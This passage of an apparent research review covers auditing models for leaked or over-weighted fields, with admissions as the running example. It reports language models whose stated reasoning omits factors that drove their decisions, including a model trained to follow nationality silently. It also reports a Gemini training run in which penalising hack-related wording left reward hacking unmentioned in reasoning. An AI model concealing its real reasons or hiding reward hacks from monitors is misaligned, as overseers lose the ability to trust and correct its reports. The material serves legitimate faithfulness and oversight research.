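On the Trial data, the cutoff caught the two text columns but missed the numerical copy, which ranked sixth. Removing two of the three leaks left the score at 0.434, while removing all three by hand brought it back to about the clean level. The researchers suggest that the three columns may have split the credit, leaving the numerical one below the cutoff, which is plausible but untested. They also scaled the scores for text and numerical columns separately before applying the cutoff, which could have had the same effect. Scoring the numerical column on its own would help to distinguish the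 two explanations.

The researchers calculated the gradients for a simple stand-in classifier rather than the model that made the predictions, so a high score shows influence on the stand-in. This may explain how the planted Avito columns could rank highly without affecting the real predictions. With all 20 columns planted at once, the AUROC of the ranking was somewhat lower, between 0.81 and 0.96.

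The team's follow-up, which has the same main title and the subtitle *Model Dependence and Evaluation Reliability*, extends the test to 13 tasks and compares integrated gradients with two alternatives. One removes each column in turn and measures the effect on the model. The other, mutual information, measures how closely each column is associated with the label, without using a model. With three planted columns in the main table, the AUROC was 0.91 for integrated gradients, 0.87 for removal and 0.69 for mutual information. With all 20, it was 0.76, 0.66 and 0.61. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, removal scored higher than integrated gradients with three columns (0.68 against 0.60) but lower with 20 (0.52 against 0.61). Removal's lower score with 20 fits the known weakness of removing one column at a time when there are copies.

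All three methods were poor at finding leaks in linked tables. For columns two links away, integrated gradients had an AUROC of 0.28, worse than guessing. Those columns also had little effect on most predictions, partly because the model often didn't sample the rows that contained them.

The follow-up also tested four tasks on real sales data, where the leaks were fields that are legitimate prediction targets in other tasks. These leaks lowered average macro-F1 from 0.362 to 0.293, and removing the flagged columns raised it only to 0.294. Automatic deletion is therefore a bad idea, but the ranking can still guide an audit. In 88% of runs with three planted columns in the main table, at least one was among the top five, and on average the top five included two of the three. An auditor could check where those five columns came from and test removing them singly and together, which is far less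 work than doing this for all 120 or so columns in the larger databases.

### Tracing the decision inside a language model

The methods so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, examined the model's internal computation. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews, and planted one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, but the model still learned to rely on them. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers inserted the name planted in negative reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they inserted the name planted in positive reviews.

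GPT-2 processes text in layers. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier words to later positions. To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran the model on a review with a neutral name, but replaced selected internal signals with those from a run on the same review with the "bad" actor's name. Replacing the signals along one path, from the first layer's processing of the name to a few heads in the last layers, reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews. These heads pushed the model towards a label based on the name alone, before it processed the rest of the review.

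*Head-based Token Attribution* turns this into a score for each word $i$:

$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot \text{LD}\big(x_i^{\,l-1}\,W^{l,h}_{VO}\big)$$

The sum covers the heads $\mathcal{H}$ whose output clearly favours one label, where $l$ is the layer and $h$ the head. $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the head's attention to word $i$ from the last position $T$, where the model gives its answer. The product $x_i^{\,l-1} W^{l,h}_{VO}$ is the information the head would copy from that word, and LD measures how strongly this information favours one label over the other. A word scores high only if a head attends to it and the information copied from it favours one label.

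Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether the scores could distinguish the planted "bad" actor from random names. Their method and LIME had similar AUROCs, both better than integrated gradients, but their method separated the two groups of scores more widely, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff. It also needs only one run of the model per review, while LIME needs 3,000. On ordinary reviews, their method was better than both at picking out a rating such as "4/10", and it scored the "10" higher than the "4", since the verdict isn't clear until both numbers have appeared.

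Switching off the heads it identified reduced the average accuracy loss caused by the misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6, with almost no change in accuracy on the original reviews. This is stronger evidence than a high score alone, because it shows that the heads affected the decision. After the repair, the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than a point, but the "good" actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points.

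The main evidence for the method comes from actors' names in one small model, and the method needs access to the model's internals. It can also mislead when a model reads the whole text properly, because the model may gather its conclusions about a sentence at the final full stop, and the method would then attribute the output to the full stop. The approach looks promising for a rating buried in a long admissions prompt, but nobody has tested it on such prompts in a large current model.

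### Explanations that give away the class

"Label leakage" has a second meaning in the attribution literature. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, pointed out that an explanation can reveal which class the user asked about. Methods such as SHAP and LIME explain one chosen class at a time. Suppose a model gives an applicant with superb grades and a weak essay a 50% chance of an offer. An explanation of "offer" highlights the grades, and someone who sees only the highlighted part would think an offer almost certain. An explanation of "rejection" highlights the essay, which makes rejection look almost certain. The choice of what to highlight adds information that was not in the model's prediction.

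Jethani and colleagues propose explanations that keep the predicted probabilities close to those for the whole input. In this example, such an explanation would have to include both the grades and the essay.

This problem can arise with clean data, and deleting the committee's rating would not solve it. Conversely, a model that copies a leaked rating can still produce an explanation without this problem. The problem and the leak interact when an auditor looks only at the fields that support the predicted class. A high rating highlighted next to "offer" may look decisive even if the grades and essay counted strongly against an offer, so the auditor should look at the negative credits as well as the positive ones.

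## Whether the model's stated reasons mention the field

Many current language models write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before they give an opinion of an applicant, and almost any model will explain its opinion on request. If the model writes that the committee's rating decided its opinion, the university seems to have learned, without editing any files, that the model relies on the rating.

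Checking whether the model's stated reasons mention the field works only if those reasons are *faithful*, meaning that the factors the model names are the ones that change its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where they are not. GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified nurse from a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a line about their character and skills. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

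### The hint test

The *hint test* measures how often a model acknowledges a cue that changed its answer. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. The tester then takes the cases where the model switches to that option and calculates the share in which its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). One hint, a block of metadata above the question that contains an "answer key", closely resembles a leaked field. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, across all the hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

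Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, which gave 5,976 attempts for each kind of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
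|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading software expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

On the metadata hint, the models failed to mention the leaked answer in roughly 30% to 40% of the cases where it had apparently changed theirs. The models differed widely. Based on Claude's judgements, the averages across hints were 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, and parameter count explained very little of the variation.

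The professor's opinion is the closest match to a committee's rating, since both are an expert's verdict on the case. The two methods also disagree most about it. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude found that only about half of the traces treated the opinion as something the answer depended on. A model could easily do the same with a rating, listing it in a recap of the file and then arguing from the essay. Searching reasoning traces for the word "rating" would count those recaps as acknowledgements.

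Young ran each version of a question only once, so some of the switches where the model didn't mention the hint may have had nothing to do with it. The sixth kind of hint gives an idea of how many, because it added no text and only moved the target option to first place, yet 186 answers switched to the target. If 186 of the 1,531 switches under the metadata hint were also unrelated to the hint, and none of those responses mentioned it, the acknowledgement rate for the remaining switches would be about 80% instead of 70%. With the same adjustment, the rate for the hint about a supposed earlier answer would rise from 36% to about 50%.

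DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the tests, and the judges may have applied different standards. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends heavily on how the tester words the hint and defines an acknowledgement, so it makes little sense to quote one as a fixed property of a model.

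The result depends even more on whether the tester reads the reasoning trace or the final answer. A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room for reasons. In either case, a university that sees only the final text will miss most of the acknowledgements.

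### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

The hint test needs a planted cue with a known target. *Walk the Talk?* measures faithfulness in four steps, using the information already in the question.

A second language model lists the *concepts* in the question, such as a patient's age or test results, and sorts them into categories. It then makes counterfactual edits to the question, each removing one concept or replacing its value. The model under test answers the original and each edited version 50 times, explaining its answer each time.

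The next step is to estimate how much each edit changes the answers. For a question $x$ and a concept $C$, the causal effect is

$$\text{CE}(x,C) = \text{average over edits of } \sum_y Q(y)\,\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the original question and $Q(y)$ is its probability after the edit. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the edit changes nothing. If removing the committee's rating lowers the probability of an offer from 90% to 50%, the effect is 0.51. If removing the essay lowers it from 90% to 88%, the effect is 0.002.

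Fifty answers give only a noisy estimate of each probability, so Matton and colleagues fit a *Bayesian hierarchical model* to the whole dataset. They assume that concepts in the same category tend to have effects of similar size, which lets them use data on the other concepts to improve each estimate when samples are small. This could understate the effect of a single dominant field that shares a category with several unimportant ones.

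Finally, the second language model reads the explanations across the original and edited questions and records how often they cite each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these citation rates and the causal effects. It is 1 if concepts with larger effects are cited proportionally more often, and negative if concepts with smaller effects tend to be cited more often. A second hierarchical model pools the correlations because a single question may contain only a few concepts.

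On 30 questions from US medical licensing exams, the score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), 0.34 for GPT-4o (0.05 to 0.65) and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals overlap, so the order could be due to chance. All three scores are probably above zero, and none is close to 1.

In one question, Claude must choose the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. Removing her mental state on arrival from the question changed Claude's answers more than removing any other concept, with an effect of 0.32, yet none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and 96% mentioned her refusal of treatment, which had an effect of 0.10. A doctor reading those explanations would misunderstand what the answer depended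 on.

The overall score is less useful for an audit of a single field. Matton and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 which of two volunteers at a bake sale, a rich man and a low-income man, was incompetent. Its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.37, but cited their wealth only 2% of the time, although wealth had an effect of 0.28. The faithfulness score was still 0.72, because the explanations were right about the tasks and about a third concept that hardly mattered. A model could likewise score well while almost never mentioning the committee's rating, so the university would learn more from the rating's own effect and citation rate.

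### Attempts to make explanations more faithful

The gap between a model's stated and real reasons would matter less if prompting could close it. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) used the same score to compare ways of prompting GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama models on 20 medical exam questions. The study varied the number of worked examples in the prompt and whether the explanation came before or after the answer. It also compared instruction-tuned Llama models with the versions without this training.

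The paper concludes that examples and prompting strongly influence faithfulness, but 20 questions are too few to show it. With no examples, the scores were 0.17 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.22 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.29 for the 8-billion-parameter one, each with a 90% interval of about ±0.3. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and prompt had an interval entirely above zero, both for the smaller Llama. Explaining after answering gave GPT-4.1-mini its lowest score of any prompt (0.06) and the smaller Llama its highest (0.42), a difference that could be noise.

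Instruction tuning raised the score from 0.08 to 0.22 for the larger Llama and from 0.02 to 0.29 for the smaller one. These intervals also overlap. McMillan and colleagues add that the untuned models wrote confusing explanations and reacted strongly to any edit, so the tuned models may have scored higher simply because they follow instructions more consistently.

One of the prompts replaced the key concepts with placeholders such as "[Location]", asked the model which ones it needed to see, and then revealed only those. This barely changed the faithfulness scores, and accuracy fell from 92% to 86% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 78% to 61% for the larger Llama. The prompt is still interesting because a model that never asks for the committee's rating cannot use it, whatever it writes afterwards. Requests for a hidden field are also easier to count than mentions of it in an explanation, though a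 model might ask for fields it doesn't need.

### A model trained to decide by one attribute

The models in these tests had learned their habits in earlier training. A small experiment on loan applications shows what can happen to a model's reasoning when it learns to rely on a single field.

The experimenters wrote applicant descriptions with age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses, and labelled every Canadian "approve" and every American "reject". They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open chat model, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct recommendations and the right format but neither rewarded nor penalized the content of its reasoning. After about 150 training steps, the model followed nationality in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases.

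The model never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly in an opening recap of the application. In one pair of applications, the applicant was a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The model approved the Canadian version, writing that the deficit was too small to be a major concern, and rejected the American version, writing that the deficit made default a relatively high risk. Each response looks reasonable alone, and the effect of nationality is visible only when the two are compared.

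The experimenters also tested whether nationality affected the decision through the written reasoning or independently of it. They took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the old reasoning and had the model produce a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. That fell to 75% when the model could add to the old reasoning, and to about 37% when it had to rewrite the second half. Nationality had evidently shaped the reasoning, which then led to the recommendation. In counterfactual editing, the model therefore has to write its reasoning again after each edit. A tester who changes a field but reuses the old reasoning would find very little reliance, even in a model that follows the field almost perfectly.

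One likely reason the model doesn't mention nationality is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already sometimes does, so if it never cites nationality at the start, there is no such response to reward. Chat models may also avoid citing nationality because it is an improper ground for a loan decision. But acknowledgement changed only modestly for more acceptable attributes as well. A model can also name the right field but misdescribe how it uses it. In one variant, only applicants whose expenses exceeded their income were labeled as approved. The trained model often called net income important, as it had before training, but its arguments about net income were inconsistent from one applicant to the next.

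These results are preliminary and come from one small model on an easy task that needs no reasoning. It would be harder for a model to leave a cue out of its stated reasons if it needed several reasoning steps to use that cue.

### Unmentioned factors in ordinary decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that affect models' decisions without being mentioned in their reasoning, in models that had not been trained to rely on them. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. A language model suggested concepts that might matter, such as writing formality or fluency in Spanish, and wrote two versions of each file, one with more of the concept and one with less. The researchers reported a concept if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the pairs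 whose decisions differed. Repeating a fact from the file without using it as a reason did not count as citing it.

Adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications. Religion appeared in the model's reasoning in 12.4% of the pairs where the two versions of an application got different decisions. In hiring, gender, race and Spanish each had an effect of about 3 to 5 points that did not appear in its reasoning.

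The 12.4% figure probably understates how often the model acknowledged a real influence. An effect of 3.7 points is a surplus of about 93 approvals, but the reported p-value implies that the decisions differed in roughly 350 pairs. Most of these differences may be random, since the model answered each version only once. If religion caused only the surplus, and all the acknowledgements were in those cases, the model cited religion in nearly half of the cases where it affected the decision.

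The method would probably also miss a committee's rating because, to save money, it drops any concept that the model cites in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. If a model cited the rating in 40% of files and followed it without mentioning it in the rest, the method would not detect this. When testers already suspect a particular field, they should skip that filter and report the field's effect and its citation rate separately.

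### When training penalises what the model writes

Developers who read reasoning traces may be tempted to train away whatever they dislike there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

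Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

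Someone monitoring only the wording would have concluded that the problem was shrinking fast. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as their traces in the solutions did, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). The number of acknowledged hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, so most of the 61% drop in such wording must come from the model using fewer of these words per hack.

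In a comparable run where the process that assigned rewards had no access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. Both runs were small and outside any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But an admissions model could pose a similar risk. If the university penalised every trace that cited the committee's rating, the model's easiest way to avoid the penalty would be to keep using the rating without mentioning it.

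### What a mention proves

A mention of the rating shows that the model processed the field, but not that the field changed the decision. In the bake-sale question, GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers. A mention becomes strong evidence when the decision also changes after the rating is edited, as in the hint test. A specific claim is more useful than a vague one because the university can check it. If the model writes that it would have rejected the applicant without the high rating, the university can delete the rating and run the model again.

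Stated reasons that don't mention the field prove much less, because a judge whose score shifts with an earlier score can still justify the new one entirely by the answer's merits. Hint tests may also overstate how often models acknowledge leaked fields, because the hints in those tests point to wrong answers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A committee's rating is usually right, so it is probably more like a helpful hint.

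Reading more traces doesn't necessarily help. If a model's traces cited a field as a reason in 70% of the files where it affected the decision, independently each time, the chance that none of five such traces would cite it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But reading five traces from the loan model would not have revealed its reliance on nationality, because it followed nationality almost every time and its traces never cited it. To interpret traces that don't cite the rating, the university needs to know how often this model's traces cite it when it affects the decision. The university can estimate that rate by editing the rating in a sample of files, keeping those where the decision changes reliably over repeated runs, and counting how many of the traces give the rating as a reason. These edits already measure the reliance, but the rate also indicates how much the university can learn from traces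 of later files that nobody has time to edit.

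## Admissions ratings and the question of legitimate use

If a university edits the committee's rating and its model's decisions change, the university knows that the model relies on the rating, but not whether that is a fault. Two economists argued over a closely related question in a lawsuit that Students for Fair Admissions brought against Harvard in 2014, alleging discrimination against Asian American applicants. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University analysed the admissions data for the plaintiff, and David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, did so for Harvard. Both used logistic regression on largely the same files, but they reached opposite conclusions, in large part because they disagreed about whether to include one rating.

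### What the two ratings recorded

Harvard's admissions officers rated each applicant's academic record, extracurricular activities, athletics, personal qualities, and letters from teachers and school counsellors. They also gave an overall rating. The best score was 1. On the personal rating, which covered qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness, a 2 meant "very strong" and a 3 "generally positive". The officers then met as a committee to decide.

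The overall and personal ratings were both strongly related to the admission decision. According to the *Rebuttal Expert Report of Peter S. Arcidiacono*, Harvard admitted 61% of white applicants with an overall rating of 2, compared with about 5% of white applicants as a whole. These figures exclude recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants with links to donors. In *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022) report that 84% of admitted white applicants had a personal rating of 2 or better, compared with 18% of rejected white applicants.

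Someone who wanted to predict the committee's decision would reasonably use both ratings. Arcidiacono and Card instead asked whether an Asian American applicant would have had a better chance if Harvard had treated the same file as a white applicant's. Suppose readers mark an applicant down from 2 to 3 because of race, and the committee then treats everyone with a 3 alike. A model that includes the rating compares this applicant with white applicants who also have a 3, so it estimates no effect of race, even though race lowered the applicant's chances.

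Harvard acknowledged that readers could consider race in the overall rating, so both experts left it out. They disagreed about the personal rating, and a simplified model shows why the data could not settle the matter. Suppose that race changes the committee's score for an applicant directly by $a$, and that each point of personal rating, coded so that higher is better, adds $b$. Among applicants who look the same in the database, Asian Americans' ratings differ from white applicants' by $c + q$. Here $c$ is the readers' reaction to race, and $q$ reflects real differences that readers can see in essays and letters but that the database lacks. Then

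$$\text{effect of race} = a + bc$$

$$\text{estimate with the rating} = a, \qquad \text{estimate without it} = a + b(c + q)$$

An estimate that includes the rating misses $bc$, and one that leaves the rating out wrongly adds $bq$. We can estimate the sum $c + q$ from the data, but not $c$ and $q$ separately. Arcidiacono argued that the gap was mostly $c$, and Card argued that it was mostly $q$.

### The case for leaving the personal rating out

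Arcidiacono's best evidence was how closely the personal rating resembled the overall rating. Among applicants in the top tenth by grades and test scores, 22% of Asian Americans had a personal rating of 2 or better, compared with 30% of white, 34% of Hispanic and 47% of African American applicants. The four groups were in the same order on the overall rating. A disadvantaged background also raised both ratings less for African American applicants than for other applicants, a pattern that did not appear in the other ratings.

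Alumni who interviewed applicants judged them differently from the readers, giving personal ratings of 2 or better to about half of both white and Asian American applicants. Admissions officers also testified that they had no reason to think Asian Americans had weaker personal qualities. Arcidiacono added that Card had dropped the overall rating because race affected it, and that to be consistent, he should drop the personal rating too.

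Arcidiacono and colleagues, two of whom worked for the plaintiff, also make an argument that doesn't depend on Harvard's numbers. They argue that if a rating is an acceptable control merely because the decision-makers used it, any employer can hide discrimination by creating a rating that marks down the group it dislikes.

### The case for keeping it

Card (2018) replied in *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D* that the personal rating was the best available record of something Harvard valued. Readers based it partly on the applicant's essay and the full text of the recommendation letters, which were not in the database. If white applicants were stronger on average in those documents, a model without the rating would wrongly attribute their advantage to race.

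Card also pointed to an inconsistency in how Arcidiacono treated unexplained gaps. Arcidiacono's models of the academic and extracurricular ratings showed an unexplained gap in favour of Asian Americans, which he attributed to strengths missing from the database. But he treated an unexplained gap against them in the personal rating as evidence of bias. Arcidiacono replied that Asian Americans were stronger on the recorded factors behind all three ratings, so one would expect them to be stronger on the unrecorded ones too. Card considered the non-academic factors the relevant ones, and white applicants did better on those. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, 42% of white applicants had very strong combined ratings from teachers, counsellors and alumni, compared with 38% of Asian Americans.

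Arcidiacono and Card also disagreed about what further data would show. Adding controls for schools, neighbourhoods and these outside ratings to Arcidiacono's model of the personal rating shrank the coefficient for Asian Americans from −0.547 to −0.391. Card expected that controlling for the essays would shrink it further. Arcidiacono noted that the gap was about the same with all of the roughly 200 controls, including academic ones, as it was with none.

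In a filing in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Harvard argued that even a rating affected by race should not simply be excluded. As an alternative, Card used Arcidiacono's models to predict the academic, extracurricular and personal ratings each applicant would have received without the effect of race, and replaced the real ratings with these predictions. The estimated penalty grew slightly but stayed far from statistical significance.

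Two problems make this test less convincing. Card gave each applicant the single most probable rating. Only about a fifth of applicants had a personal rating of 2 or better, so most of those who earned a 2 were probably assigned a 3, and much of the information Card wanted to keep was lost. The adjustment also removed Asian Americans' unexplained advantage in the other two ratings, which would partly cancel the effect of correcting the personal rating.

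### How the estimates and the fit changed

Arcidiacono and colleagues report the fit of each model as a *pseudo-R²*, which is

$$1 - \frac{\text{model's total loss}}{\text{loss when every applicant gets the average admission rate}}$$

with the same loss that logistic regression minimises in training. It is 0 for a model that knows only the admission rate and 1 for a perfect one. Each row of the table adds inputs to the row above. The coefficients are in log-odds, and from the third row on they apply to men who are not from disadvantaged backgrounds.

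| Inputs | Pseudo-R² | Coefficient for Asian Americans | Average change in chance of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.078 | +0.057 | |
| Plus grades and test scores | 0.260 | −0.434 | |
| Plus school, neighbourhood and interactions between race and other traits | 0.283 | −0.378 | |
| Plus all ratings except overall and personal | 0.556 | −0.466 | −1.02 points |
| Plus personal rating | 0.604 | −0.330 | −0.54 points |

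Arcidiacono preferred the fourth model, which estimates that Asian Americans' admission rate of about 5% would have been 19% higher without the penalty. Adding the personal rating cut the estimated penalty by almost half, though it improved the fit only a little because that rating overlaps with the others. In terms of the simplified model, the effect of race is roughly −0.54 if the whole gap in personal ratings was deserved, and roughly −1.02 if none of it was. Both estimates are statistically significant.

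Card's preferred estimate was −0.05 points, which is not significant. The personal rating therefore accounts for only about half of the difference between the two experts' estimates. Card also included the athletes and other special categories, added parents' occupations, intended careers and staff interviews, and fitted a separate model for each year. Arcidiacono objected to most of these choices, for example because the recorded occupations fluctuated implausibly from year to year. But according to Arcidiacono and colleagues, removing only the personal rating from Card's model produces a significant penalty.

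The fourth model's good fit has limited value as evidence. An earlier version of *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2020) compared it with models of journal editors' decisions, whose fit never exceeded 0.5 even with the referees' recommendations as inputs, and concluded that little room remained for missing factors. Card had already argued in 2018, about the model of the personal rating, that a good fit doesn't rule out missing factors. Card's example was Arcidiacono's model of the academic rating, which had a pseudo-R² of 0.56 and a racial gap that Arcidiacono attributed to such factors. The table also shows that about half of the fourth model's fit comes from ratings by Harvard's officers, who then voted on the applicants. Their ratings would predict their votes well even if both departed from the applicants' real qualities in the same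 way.

### What the courts made of it

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) accepted the general rule that a model should leave out variables that race has affected, because they absorb part of the effect of race, but added that leaving them out can make a model less accurate. It found a significant negative relationship between being Asian American and the personal rating, whichever reasonable set of observable factors one held constant. In Arcidiacono's model, a typical Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a personal rating of 2 or better, and would have had a 21.6% chance without the effect of race. Harvard had offered no competing model of the rating.

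The court nevertheless thought this overstated the direct effect of race. It believed the officers' testimony that they had not used race in the personal rating, and it noted that the model left out essays and that teachers' and counsellors' letters probably explained part of the gap. It concluded that implicit bias might have had a slight effect, but that most of the gap more likely came from the letters and other inputs or from real differences. It also wrote that the gap had "not been fully and satisfactorily explained".

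*The Harvard Admissions Lawsuit Decision, Analyzed* (The Harvard Crimson, 2019) reports that the judge, Allison Burroughs, called both experts' models viable but preferred a modified version of Card's. She ruled for Harvard. *Full Report* (Harvard Magazine, 2019) quotes her observation that the plaintiff had not produced a single applicant who should have got in but for an unfairly low personal rating. The lack of such an applicant is weak evidence against a small average bias, because a shift of four percentage points in the chance of a good rating would not show in any one file, much as the loan model's use of nationality did not show in any one response.

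An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2020, according to Harvard Magazine's *Appeals Court Rules in Harvard’s Favor in Admissions Lawsuit*. The Supreme Court reversed it in 2023 and held Harvard's use of race unlawful, without deciding which economist was right about the personal rating. Arcidiacono and colleagues consider it impractical for outsiders to invent applicants in enough detail for an experiment, but Harvard could have gathered better evidence on that question by asking officers to rate real files with and without the applicant's name and race. If hiding race had narrowed the gap, the reduction would have been an estimate of $c$.

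### Committee scores that predict poorly

Harvard's overall rating closely tracked the admissions decision, but a committee's scores can also be weak predictors of its decisions. Studies of physics graduate admissions found that test scores and grades dominated a model of the old admissions process. The committee later scored applicants on a rubric, a list of separate criteria. According to a published comment on this work, a model given those rubric scores reached an AUROC of only 0.67, compared with 0.76 for the model of the old data.

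If the rubric scores had determined the decisions, the AUROC would have been close to 1. An AUROC of 0.67 means that the model ranks the rejected applicant above the admitted one in about a third of pairs. The committee may have decided partly on matters outside the rubric, such as which research groups had places, or the scores may have been too coarse to separate good applicants. The two AUROCs come from different admissions processes, so comparing them doesn't show that rubric scores are less informative than grades.

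Measuring the sufficiency of these scores would have shown an auditor that they do not come close to stating the answer, even though the committee wrote them. But even with a low AUROC, the scores are not legitimate inputs if the model has to run before the committee gives them.

### How much reliance the evidence warrants

A model can give even a legitimate field too much or too little weight. A flip rate can't show which, because some decisions ought to change when an informative field changes. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) therefore calculates how large the change should be.

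The researchers had four language models choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. Because they generated the patients, they knew what every field predicted. Some fields always carried information about the patient's risk. Others, the *proxies*, differed on average between two hidden groups, and the researchers controlled whether they predicted risk. In the main test, each prompt also included 80 example patients with their risk scores. To measure reliance on the proxies, the researchers gave one patient the proxy values they would have had in each group and recorded how much the model's probability of choosing that patient changed. They averaged this change over 99 pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

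They then made the same edits for a simple statistical model, a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples. The comparison is

$$\text{excess reliance} = \text{language model's change} - \text{regression's change}$$

A clearly positive result indicates over-reliance and a clearly negative one under-reliance.

When the proxies were useless, the regression's average change was zero, but the language models' choices moved by 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. As the researchers made the proxies more predictive, the regression's change rose to 23 points, while the language models' hardly rose, with the average for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen going up by only 0.05 points for each extra point in the regression. DeepSeek's choices moved by 24 points when the proxies warranted no change, and by 21 points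 when they warranted a change of 23. An audit that recorded only the size of the change would treat these two results as the same.

Wu and Xiao also found under-reliance. In prompts without examples, they compared the models with the true scoring rule instead of the regression. When they renamed predictive proxies after neighbourhoods and occupations, Claude's reliance fell 9.6 to 12.1 points short of the rule. The new names may have misled it, since the prompt described higher values as worse but one field was now called a "community health index", which suggests that higher is better.

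The regression is a demanding standard because Wu and Xiao specified the form of the relationship and the amount of noise for it, whereas a language model has to infer both from 80 rows of numbers. A language model may also treat any medical-sounding measurement as relevant, which is sensible outside a simulation. The excess is real relative to the examples, but it may be smaller for familiar fields whose names reflect what they predict.

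In a further experiment, the researchers divided each useless proxy into four bands and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. The ordered labels increased reliance by 10.1 points for Claude, 16.7 for Qwen and 5.3 for GPT. DeepSeek's increase of 5.6 could be due to chance. A committee's rating is also an ordered scale, so a model may rely on it partly because it looks like one. The university could test this by replacing the digits with codes, as long as the prompt contains enough past files for the model to learn what the codes mean.

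To apply the whole method, the university has to choose an outcome for the regression to predict. If it chooses the committee's past decisions, heavy reliance on the rating will count as warranted, since the rating predicts those decisions very well. If it chooses students' later results, the warranted reliance may be much smaller, though that estimate will be less certain because results exist only for students the university admitted. The calculation can show how much weight a field deserves for a given outcome, but someone still has to decide which outcome is right.

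### Predicting from rubric items

A 2026 proposal would base predictions on many separate rubric items, each a narrow judgement about the file, instead of training a model on past decisions. Such a model learns whatever influenced the committee, including any penalty hidden in a rating. With separate items, a reader can check each score against the essay or transcript, and no single field contains the verdict.

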